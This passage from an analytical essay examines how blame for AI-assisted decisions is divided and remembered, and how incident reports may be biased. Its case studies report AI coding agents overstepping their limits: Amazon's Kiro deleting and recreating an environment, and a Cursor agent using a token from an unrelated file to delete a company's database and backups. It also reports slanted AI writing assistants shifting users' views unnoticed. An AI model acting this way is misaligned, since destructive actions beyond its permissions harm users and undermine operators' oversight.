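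Most of these judgements cost the participants nothing. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants had to pay to punish someone. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and giving 40 of them to a carbon-offset charity. The points were worth real money. Some of the choosers first read advice to be selfish or to share, written by either GPT-4 or a person. Then 633 Americans saw what kind of advice each chooser had received and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the chooser.

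Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had been selfish without any advice. Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a person (4.35 points). When asked to divide responsibility between chooser and adviser, participants gave 36 per cent to an AI adviser and 38 per cent to a human one, a small but statistically detectable difference. They could punish only the chooser, and they never saw the wording of the advice, so the experiment does not show how they would treat someone whom an AI had persuaded or misled.

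Participants punished selfish people more if they had ignored advice to share, spending about 6.1 points on them, again with little difference between AI and human advice. Mock jurors show a similar tendency in medical cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public decided whether a radiologist was liable for missing an abnormality. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if an AI had detected the abnormality. Telling them the AI's error rate weakened the effect, presumably because it showed them why a careful doctor might have disagreed with the AI.

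Users who expect to be judged this way have an incentive to go along with the AI, because readers may make some allowance for the officer if she accepts a wrong recommendation but hold it against her if she overrides a right one.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how onlookers can misplace blame when an automated system fails. They may blame the person nearest to the system, even though that person had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people behind it. The name compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

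One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the filter whose blockage began the accident. Newspapers, working from press releases by the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, mostly reported human error. An Associated Press story mentioned the confusing design of control rooms only at the end.

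Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the public account focused on them when other people had determined what they could see and do. She finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and expects it with self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

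These cases show that moral crumple zones can occur, but not how often, because Elish chose well-known accidents that illustrate the idea and studied news coverage rather than what readers concluded from it. A test would also have to establish that the person had little control, since someone who could easily have prevented the harm may deserve a large share of the blame.

The experiment that comes closest to varying control is in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues. People blamed a human more for an AI's mistake when they knew that the human could in theory have taken over. This fits Elish's argument well, because a company can add a manual mode without giving the user the time or information to use it.

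Two other results support this. In the loan studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, onlookers held the bank employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports a survey of almost 5,000 people, who blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars for accidents in which both had made mistakes.

In the bank-hack experiments, by contrast, Brown got much less blame than the AI when the AI chose the means, so the user evidently does not always take the blame.

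Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent, such as a chatbot or robot, that performed equally well. In the 12 studies that measured responsibility, people assigned the agent 0.51 standard deviations less responsibility than the human. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for agents was lower than about 70 per cent of the ratings for humans. The gap was 0.63 standard deviations in the nine studies of imagined interactions and 0.19 in the three laboratory studies of live interactions, where it was too small to distinguish from zero with so few studies.

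The pooled result supports part of the crumple-zone idea, because a machine tends to get less blame than a human in the same position. However, the participants were judging their own real or imagined partner, so they were not onlookers. The result also doesn't show who gets the blame that the machine doesn't, which could go to the developer or the deployer as easily as to the user.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame they first placed on an AI. They trained 199 mock jurors in simplified legal tests for fault and gave each juror two cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. After learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they divided it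 again among the other three.

About 36 per cent of the jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues' examples include three jurors who had each assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was removed from the case, one juror moved all 15 of its points to the deployer. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12 for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. The third reduced the deployer's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

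If the deployer should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee, then removing the AI as an option sent some of its fault to the wrong party in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed it. Much of this was only the other parties' shares growing in proportion. The victim or user gained more than that in 26 of 95 judgements, and the user was among those who did in 16, or about one in six, so both sometimes served as crumple zones for the AI. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since no group divided the fault a second time with the AI still available.

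How much blame shifts also depends on how researchers ask about it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes work by the psychologist Minjoo Joo on AI systems that seem to have humanlike minds. Participants blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. The loan studies and the mock-juror study both used divided scales, which may exaggerate how much blame shifts. The scales can't be the whole explanation, because the bank-hack and driving experiments used separate ratings and still found that participants held the user less responsible.

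### When blaming the AI helps the person who reports

The experiments suggest that blaming the AI protects a user mainly when readers believe the AI chose the harmful action itself. If they see it as a tool or an adviser, the protection is small, and an unused override or a skipped check can cancel it. The bank's system produced a score and a recommendation, so readers would probably treat it as an adviser and excuse the officer about as much as if she had followed a colleague's advice. If they also learn that her screen had an override button, they may blame her more, even if she had sixty files to clear that day. She would probably do better to explain why she could not use the button than to call the system autonomous.

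In the bank-hack experiments, people blamed the developer about equally whether the AI had followed a user's criminal order or had chosen the crime itself, so a developer gains little by stressing how independently its product acted. A deployer may gain more, because jurors who first blame the AI and then have to reassign its share often give part of it to the user or the victim. The deployer then pays less than if jurors had treated the AI's fault as the deployer's from the start.

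In nearly all of these experiments, participants read an account they had no reason to doubt. The story of the bank hack even begins by stating that investigations had confirmed the facts. A reviewer who hears "the system decided" from the officer, the developer or the bank knows the speaker has something to lose, and may be less likely to believe it.

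## What people notice and remember of their own part

The loan officer in the bakery case could be wrong about her own part in the decision without meaning to mislead anyone, though a reviewer who doubts her account will probably suspect her of protecting herself. She may never have noticed how much the score swayed her, or she may have noticed and then forgotten. The review took place a year after the rejection, and people can forget within a week what an AI contributed.

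### Who had the idea

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this with 184 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They listed five short ideas for each problem and later wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and did the rest alone. They could steer the chatbot through their prompts, but could only paste in its text and delete parts of it.

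About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never seen. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with the AI. The chatbot could have helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither, which gives four combinations. The estimated share of correct answers in each was:

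| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95 per cent lower than for people working entirely alone. When the person supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds were 86 per cent lower. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. People working alone were right 92.4 per cent of the time and wrong 7.6 per cent, so their odds were about 12.2 to 1. Odds 95 per cent lower are 0.61 to 1, which means being right 38 per cent of the time (0.61 out of 1.61), a drop of about 55 percentage points. Odds 86 per cent lower are 1.7 to 1, or 63 per cent. The small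 differences from the table come from rounding.

A result of 37.7 per cent is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so something was pushing people towards the wrong answer. We can calculate from the table that people called the idea their own 92 per cent of the time when they had supplied both the idea and the sentence, 21 per cent when the AI had supplied both, and 62 and 64 per cent in the two mixed cases. People's beliefs about who had the idea therefore depended about as much on who wrote the sentence as on who actually had the idea.

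This error can take credit away from people as well as give them too much. Participants claimed 62 per cent of the AI's ideas as their own when they had written the sentences, but they also credited the AI with 36 per cent of their own ideas when it had written them up. If the loan officer put the system's "irregular income" into her own words in the bakery's file, a year later she might remember the worry as hers and accept more blame than she should. If she had spotted the quiet winters herself and let the system draft the note, the same error would shift blame to the system.

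Her confidence would not help the reviewer much. When the AI had the idea and the person wrote the sentence, participants rated their confidence about the idea's source at 80 out of 100 on average, only five points lower than when they had done everything themselves. In these cases, the more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. At the end, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. At 12 per cent, someone who got 50 answers right would guess 56.

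### How people work out where an idea came from

Psychologists mainly explain such errors with the source-monitoring account. On this account, people mostly infer where a memory came from, using the details they can recall, such as how something looked, where they were and how hard they had to think. When those details are too weak to distinguish two possible sources, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind.

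A chatbot's suggestion appears as fluent text on the same screen where the user is writing, without the face and voice that come with a colleague's suggestion. After the user has edited the text, little may be left to mark it as the AI's. Writing a sentence about the AI's idea also takes thought, and the memory of that thinking can make the idea feel like the user's own.

Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. They estimate that when people recognised an item, people remembered the source of the idea 39 per cent of the time and the source of the sentence 62 per cent of the time. Otherwise people guessed, answering "AI" 43 per cent of the time for ideas and 60 per cent for sentences. Unlike a general wish for credit, the source-monitoring account can explain why guesses leaned towards the person for ideas and towards the AI for sentences. A bare idea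 resembles one's own thought, and a polished sentence resembles a chatbot's writing. Many participants said they had looked for clues in the style, including American or British English.

Part of the difference may come from the procedure, since participants saw the sentences again but not the ideas. They also had no chat history to consult and no particular reason to remember who did what. A loan officer who can reopen the file might do better, though she would have to remember after a year instead of a week.

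### Which decision did the damage

Someone can remember every decision correctly and still be wrong about which one caused the failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Teerthaa Parakh and Karen Feigh had 26 people play six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. About once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players could watch the score change, but the final result depended on a series of linked decisions.

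The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy appeared. After a bad round, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead, which had less effect on the score. They were less likely to change the timing of the attack after a good round. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often failed to identify the decision that had lost them the game, and corrected the advice of the wrong adviser.

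This conclusion rests on what players did next, because the analysis leaves out the questionnaires in which they rated each adviser. A player who delayed the attack might have blamed the attack adviser, or might have wanted to keep aircraft in reserve. Also, the "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest in these games. Still, the difficulty is probably worse in lending, where a bank rarely learns what would have happened to a business it turned away. The officer may therefore reject hundreds of applicants before anyone tells her that one rejection was a mistake.

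### Overrating the result

People who work with an AI can also misjudge how well the work went. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each. Participants solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so they had little sense of which answers to doubt.

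Participants seem to have overrated both ChatGPT and themselves, and ChatGPT by more, so their overestimate did not come from taking credit from the AI. They thought ChatGPT alone would have solved about 17 or 18 of the problems, when it averaged 13.65. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, while a large earlier group without AI had solved 9.45.

A second experiment, with 452 people, included a group without AI and offered participants a bonus for accurately estimating their scores. AI users still overestimated theirs, according to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025). Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated the most, while AI users overestimated by a similar amount at every skill level. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most users sent ChatGPT only one prompt per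 question, which gave them few chances to discover a mistake.

In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered participants' accuracy by about 18 percentage points but raised their confidence by about 46 points. When the stakes were higher, confidence still rose by about 36 points.

Not every study finds overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted their scores on a final test and underestimated them by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 points. Those who had used AI did not differ reliably from those who had not. But the officer's situation is closer to judging answers one has just produced with an AI's help than to predicting a test score. If she overrates the decisions she makes with the system, she has little reason to write down a doubt when she closes a file, and so has no doubt to remember when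 the reviewer calls.

### Influence that people do not notice

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an AI that suggested slanted completions for their text. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the slant or of its effect on them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that warning people beforehand made no difference.

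An AI can affect judgements that people make before they see its answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, and people who first did the task alone answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. Then, after each of their answers, they saw the answer of an AI that said "sad" about 65 per cent of the time. By the last block of trials, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's were "sad" 61 per cent of the time. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

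The bank could therefore miss some of the system's influence if it compares the officer's first opinion of a file with her final decision. If she has seen hundreds of the system's scores, she may have learned from them to distrust seasonal income before she opens the bakery's file. She could then truthfully say that she had doubts about the bakery before she saw its score.

People may also underestimate how often they use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group whether they would use AI for a set of simple tasks and gave another group the same tasks with a chatbot available. The first group said they would use it for 33 per cent of the tasks, and the second used it for 47 per cent. Because the study compared one group's predictions with another group's behaviour, it is only indirect evidence about how accurately users would report their own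 past use.

### Three errors that look alike

Suppose another officer at the bank writes in a report that the score played no part in his decision, when in fact it changed his mind. He may not have noticed its influence, he may have forgotten it, or he may be denying it. The report would read the same in each case. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask him at different times and under different conditions:

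| What went wrong | His answer just after the decision, in private | His answer a year later, in private | His report |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not notice | No influence | No influence | No influence |
| He forgot | Some influence | No influence | No influence |
| He is denying it | Some influence | Some influence | No influence |

Answering the private questions would need to carry no risk for him, and ideally accurate answers would earn a reward. The investigator would also need separate evidence that the score changed his mind, such as an opinion he recorded before seeing it.

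None of the experiments above asked the same people at all three points, but there is some evidence for each error. The slanted writing suggestions are an example of unnoticed influence, and the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues is an example of forgetting. For denial, Zindulka and colleagues cite a study by Draxler and colleagues, in which people felt little ownership of AI-written text but did not publicly name the AI as its author. At the least, these people failed to disclose something they knew.

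Forgetting and denial can also merge. An officer with a job to protect may come to believe the convenient version, so even his private answer a year later would be wrong. A bank could look for this across many officers by checking whether their errors favour them more than the errors of people with nothing at stake. It would need that comparison because honest errors may not balance out. People in the memory experiment leaned towards claiming ideas even when they had nothing to gain.

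A penalty for false statements can deter an officer from denying what he knows. It can't do much about the other two errors, because someone who never noticed the influence, or has forgotten it, believes his statement is true. It could also create new errors. Two participants in the memory experiment said they had answered "AI" when they were unsure, and an employee who fears punishment for hiding AI use has good reason to do the same.

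Early records help with both honest errors, forgetting and unnoticed influence. Provenance tools can guard against forgetting by saving who produced each idea and sentence as the work happens. Zindulka and colleagues likewise argue that disclosure rules should not depend on recollection alone. Unnoticed influence is harder to deal with, because the user's own account may be wrong even on the same day. The bank could have officers enter a brief opinion before they see the score. If the first officer had written "accounts look sound, ask about the winter" and then rejected the bakery four minutes later, the reviewer could see that she had changed her mind, even if she had never realised it. Writing the note might also have made her harder to sway, as Ren's reflection questions seem to have done for students using ChatGPT.

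## What the evidence predicts for incident reports

If the bank treats the bakery's rejection as a serious failure, someone will have to write an incident report, which is an account of a harmful or nearly harmful event by someone involved or by their organisation. The loan officer might write one for her manager, the bank for its regulator, and the developer for its other customers. The experiments on blame and memory suggest how these reports will be biased. The experiments are only a guide, because most participants were filling in questionnaires or playing games, and none could lose a job over an answer.

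### Four predictions

People will under-report events that expose their own mistakes. An officer who overrode a correct recommendation has a particular reason not to report it, since onlookers punished people more for ignoring good advice. An officer who never noticed that the score swayed her cannot report that it did. Because fear and ignorance both reduce reporting, this is the most secure prediction, at perhaps 85 per cent for voluntary reports. The percentages here are judgements of how likely a fair test is to find the effect. The prediction is weaker when the law requires a report or when thousands of customers have already noticed the failure.

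The user, the deployer and the developer will each tend to attribute the decisive cause, the one their account treats as mattering most, to another party. The probability that this holds as a general tendency is about 75 per cent, but there will be exceptions. If one of the three was responsible for the decisive cause of each incident, and all three reported accurately, exactly one report in three would name its own author, whichever party was at fault. A share of 10 per cent would mean that the parties were favouring themselves, though they might all be sincere.

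There is perhaps a 65 per cent chance that individual users will mention AI assistance more often in reports of failures than in reports of successes, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Earp and colleagues, using a standard chatbot reduced the credit a blogger received but not the blame. That gives people a good reason to leave the AI out when they report a success, but only a weak reason to mention it when they report a failure. For companies that sell AI, the opposite pattern is more likely, because they want their product's successes known.

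Accounts will differ most where several parties shared control and records are sparse. Alonso and colleagues' work on voters supports this, because the partisan pattern disappeared where one party ran both governments. But in the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues, the two sides disagreed even after reading the same file. Good records should therefore be more likely to reduce disagreement about what happened (a 70 per cent chance) than about which part of it mattered (not much better than an even chance).

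### What older reports show

Companies' annual letters to shareholders are a useful precedent because managers use them to explain good and bad results to people who can punish them for the bad ones. Managers tend to link good results to causes inside the company and bad results to causes outside it, a pattern that Barry Staw and colleagues described in 1983 and Tessarolo (2010) summarises in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, found the same general pattern in letters from public utilities.

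A utility's profits depend on the weather and on prices that a regulator approves, so some of those outside causes must have been real. As with the students who consulted ChatGPT, the pattern alone does not prove a bias. Clapham and Schwenk also note that researchers disagree about whether managers write this way to impress shareholders or because that is how they see events.

Most early research studied US companies. Hooghiemstra (2003), in *The Construction of Reality*, compared 278 letters across cultures because psychologists had begun to suspect that the bias was more typical of Western societies. Pooled estimates by Mezulis and colleagues later supported that suspicion.

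A manager may blame an employee without having anything to hide. In *Self‐serving Bias and Actor‐Observer Differences In Organizations*, Gioia and Sims describe a second tendency alongside self-serving bias, in which subordinates attribute their failures to circumstances while the managers who watch them attribute the same failures to the subordinates themselves. The bank's head of lending might blame the loan officer partly for this reason and partly to protect the bank. To separate the two reasons, a researcher could ask a manager from another bank to explain the same file. Supervisors who report on an accident at work are in a similar position, since they watched the injured person's work and may also have been responsible for site safety.

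Voluntary reporting schemes in aviation give people who report their own mistakes some protection from punishment, in order to reduce under-reporting. This helps with mistakes a pilot noticed but was afraid to admit, but not with those the pilot missed. It may also skew which mistakes get reported, because a pilot who thinks a controller saw the error has more use for the protection than one who is sure nobody did. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors.

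These precedents differ from AI incidents. A user who blames an AI system is blaming another company's product, and that company may have lawyers and its own copy of the logs to dispute the claim, whereas managers who blame a bad year on the weather face no such opponent. Shareholder letters cover both good and bad years, but incident reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to study how people assign credit. "AI" is also a vaguer term than "the weather". In the cases from 2025 and 2026, it sometimes means a system that acted, sometimes a system that advised, and sometimes just a new technology that put people under pressure.

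### An outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a service used by Amazon's cloud customers went down for 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, make some changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon had written an internal report on the cause but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it. The public learned of Kiro's part only in February 2026, from the Financial Times.

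Amazon replied that the interruption was the result of "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports employees as saying that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineer had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

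Most of this is consistent. The permissions made the deletion possible and, if the employees are right, Kiro chose it. In that case, both were causes under the NESS test, because neither would have caused the outage without the other. Amazon's point about other tools shows that the permissions were dangerous with or without AI, but not that this outage would have happened if the engineer had made the change by hand. To judge that, a reviewer would want to see what the engineer asked for, what Kiro proposed, and whether the engineer saw the plan to delete before it ran.

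"User error" is also a strange name for a badly configured role. Somebody at Amazon decided what the role allowed, and one of Amazon's remedies, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, changed the deployer's rules.

Amazon was both the developer and the deployer, so it had no outside company to blame. It attributed the cause to its own staff, not to the product it sells. This contradicts the prediction if "another party" has to mean another organisation, but fits a looser version in which a party mainly protects whatever it has most to lose. Almost any statement can be made to fit the looser version afterwards, so a researcher would have to write down what each party stands to lose before reading the reports.

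A second dispute was more like the bakery case. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates Amazon's next rebuttal to 11 March, after reports that AI-written code had caused outages in its online shop. Amazon denied this, but said that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still said that "the cause was unrelated to AI" and called the event a user error that its systems had allowed to spread.

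Perhaps Amazon meant that the old wiki page would have misled a human reader too. If so, the wiki was a cause, but the advice could also be one. The advice passes the counterfactual test unless the engineer would have done the same thing without it. The loan officer's bank could use the same wording about the score of 81, and the baker could fairly ask what "unrelated" meant. Amazon disclosed the tool's part while rebutting press reports, which is some evidence against expecting an AI company to bring up AI after a failure.

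### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway stored the data. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been working in a test environment when it encountered a login credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway the command. The deletion took nine seconds, required no confirmation, and also erased the volume's backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

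Crane called the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and left the question of Anthropic's part for a later post. All five changes he demanded were for vendors to make. He mentioned that PocketOS had created and stored the token, but said Railway had given no warning that a token for managing web domains could also delete data.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. By this account, the agent decided on the deletion by itself and used a token from the customer's machine that carried the widest access available, and Railway's system carried out a properly authenticated request. Abdelwahab conceded that volume deletions through the programming interface were immediate, while customers had 48 hours to undo those made through Railway's website, and that the process for creating tokens did not make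 it obvious which level of access to choose. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

So each party largely blamed someone else, but Railway admitted much more than a strict form of the prediction allows. It had reason to, since other customers wanted to know whether the same thing could happen to them, and a company may reassure them more by reporting a repaired fault than by denying any fault.

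The two accounts show the agent running the same command, but they differ on what PocketOS could have done beforehand. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment or resource, while Abdelwahab wrote that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it. Railway's documentation from that week and its record of how PocketOS created the token could probably settle this. One case proves little, but this one is what we would expect if records narrow disputes mainly over the events they cover.

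An early report can be honest and still be wrong about the damage. Crane also wrote that three months of reservations were gone. When he published, more than 30 hours after the deletion by his count, Railway had still not told him whether recovery was possible. Railway kept separate backups off site, and Tom's Hardware later reported that the company had restored the data, apparently in full.

The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked it, after the deletion, to explain what it had done. The reply includes a statement that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, followed by a list of the rules it had broken. Whether a model's explanation of its own behaviour is good evidence is a separate problem. In an incident report, though, the reply helps the user because it presents the AI as having chosen the harmful step. In Carro and Lagnado's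 bank-hack experiments, onlookers blamed the user least when the AI made that choice.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, several banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious failures. On the evening of the 16th, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin was relying on a technology industry contact he would not name, and that he called the incidents unrelated in the same interview. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a day later he was talking about people putting new technology on top of very old computers.

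The affected organisations did not blame AI in their first public explanations. As Lichtenberg recounts, Microsoft blamed a software bug from July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and said AI agents were not involved. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems.

In private, bank executives and the NSA reportedly gave members of Congress a different account, in which the outages came from hurried repairs to security flaws that AI models had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this from a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed people. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026) much the same about the NSA and the banks, in *'A failure of implementation'*. By 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, was saying publicly that real-time AI security patching was behind the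 banks' problems, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

These explanations are partly compatible, since a patch can contain a bug. But "AI caused the outages" could mean that an AI system did something destructive, that AI wrote a faulty patch, or that AI found so many flaws that people patched too fast. The banks' account is the third, which would make AI an early cause but leave control with the people who decided how many patches to install at once and how much to test them. Even their control may have been limited. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

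The figures do show that the pressure was real. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also connected the outages to patching on a larger scale. But a large number of patches does not show that a patch caused any particular outage, and a bank has a reason to prefer this explanation because it presents a botched update as a defence against attackers. Each bank's change records would show which patch it installed before the failure and whether an AI had found the flaw that the patch fixed.

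The air traffic failure on 13 November is a useful comparison because the parties involved explained it without mentioning AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped most flights nationwide after a flood of messages overwhelmed its network. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that maintains the network, published its explanation on 30 November. FAA head Bryan Bedford gave his to Congress on 1 December, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave Congress his on 2 December. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) and ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) report what the officials said.

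| Who gave the explanation | Main cause |
|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two incompatible types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre |
| Bryan Bedford | A technician who forced an installation through on a fibre line with a flaw |
| Sean Duffy | L3Harris, though he also wanted better oversight by the FAA |
| President Trump | An "ancient" air traffic control system |

All four could be right, since the age of the network, the routers, the flawed line and the forced installation may each have been necessary to the failure. Each speaker named something that another party had made, done or neglected. L3Harris asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Duffy, who had nearly doubled his request for money to replace the old system, asked the inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

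The timing also fits, since Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, points out that L3Harris had said little about the cause until the eve of the hearings. The company may have needed the two weeks to investigate. Either way, people gave this range of explanations with no AI to blame, so anyone who finds the same range in AI incidents has to compare them with ordinary incidents before concluding that AI contributed to it.

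### What incident databases can and cannot show

A few famous cases cannot test the predictions, because they are the ones that became public. The AI Incident Database and an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, contain many more cases. Both depend on published accounts, so they repeat any omissions and errors in those accounts.

OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry written by an AI, mentions Amazon's explanation, then calls the tool's autonomous actions "central to the events". That may be correct, but Amazon's internal report was not public, so the entry was based on no better evidence than the newspapers had. Similarly, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" among the harms, although Railway recovered the data.

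Several reports of one event can rely on the same witness. The AI Incident Database has three reports on the PocketOS deletion and lists both PocketOS and Crane as deployers. One of those reports is a news article that retells Crane's post. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, also relies on Crane, and wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. A researcher who treated such articles as independent confirmation would mostly be counting Crane's account several times.

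The databases also lack a count of the times when nothing went wrong. The number of entries about a system is roughly

entries = uses × failure rate × share of failures that become public

Suppose one coding agent has 40 entries after a million tasks and another has 10 after 50,000. The second agent has fewer entries but five times the rate, at 200 per million tasks compared with 40. This comparison is fair only if failures of both agents are equally likely to become public.

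Under-reporting would make that assumption unsafe for judging who was at fault. Suppose there are 200 failures, half of them mainly the user's mistake and half mainly the AI's. If users report 10 per cent of their own mistakes and 40 per cent of the AI's, the database will hold 10 user mistakes and 40 AI mistakes. A reader would conclude that the AI was mainly at fault in 80 per cent of failures, when the true figure is 50. If developers did most of the reporting, the database could overstate the users' share instead.

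A database can show that a type of failure is possible, which is often enough to act on. A company that reads the PocketOS entry can check its own tokens without knowing how common such deletions are. The entries can also preserve what each party said at the time, before a court case or settlement gave it a reason to change its story.

### How to test the predictions

A proper test would start from the logs instead of the reports, so that it includes events nobody reported. A bank could draw several hundred AI-assisted loans at random from its records, some repaid and some in default. Rejected applications would be less useful, because the bank rarely learns how they would have turned out. Researchers would then check which of the bad loans staff had already reported. If people hide their own mistakes, staff should have reported a smaller share of the cases in which the log shows an officer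 overriding a correct warning than of those in which the officer followed wrong advice.

For each loan, the officer, a manager at the bank and an engineer at the developer would then each write an account without consulting one another. The researchers would remove names, job titles and, where possible, the outcome. Two coders would independently choose the decisive cause from a fixed list and note whether the account mentioned the AI. Coders can often guess who wrote an account from its content, so the researchers should ask them to guess and check how often they are right. A separate team would reconstruct each decision from the logs without reading the accounts.

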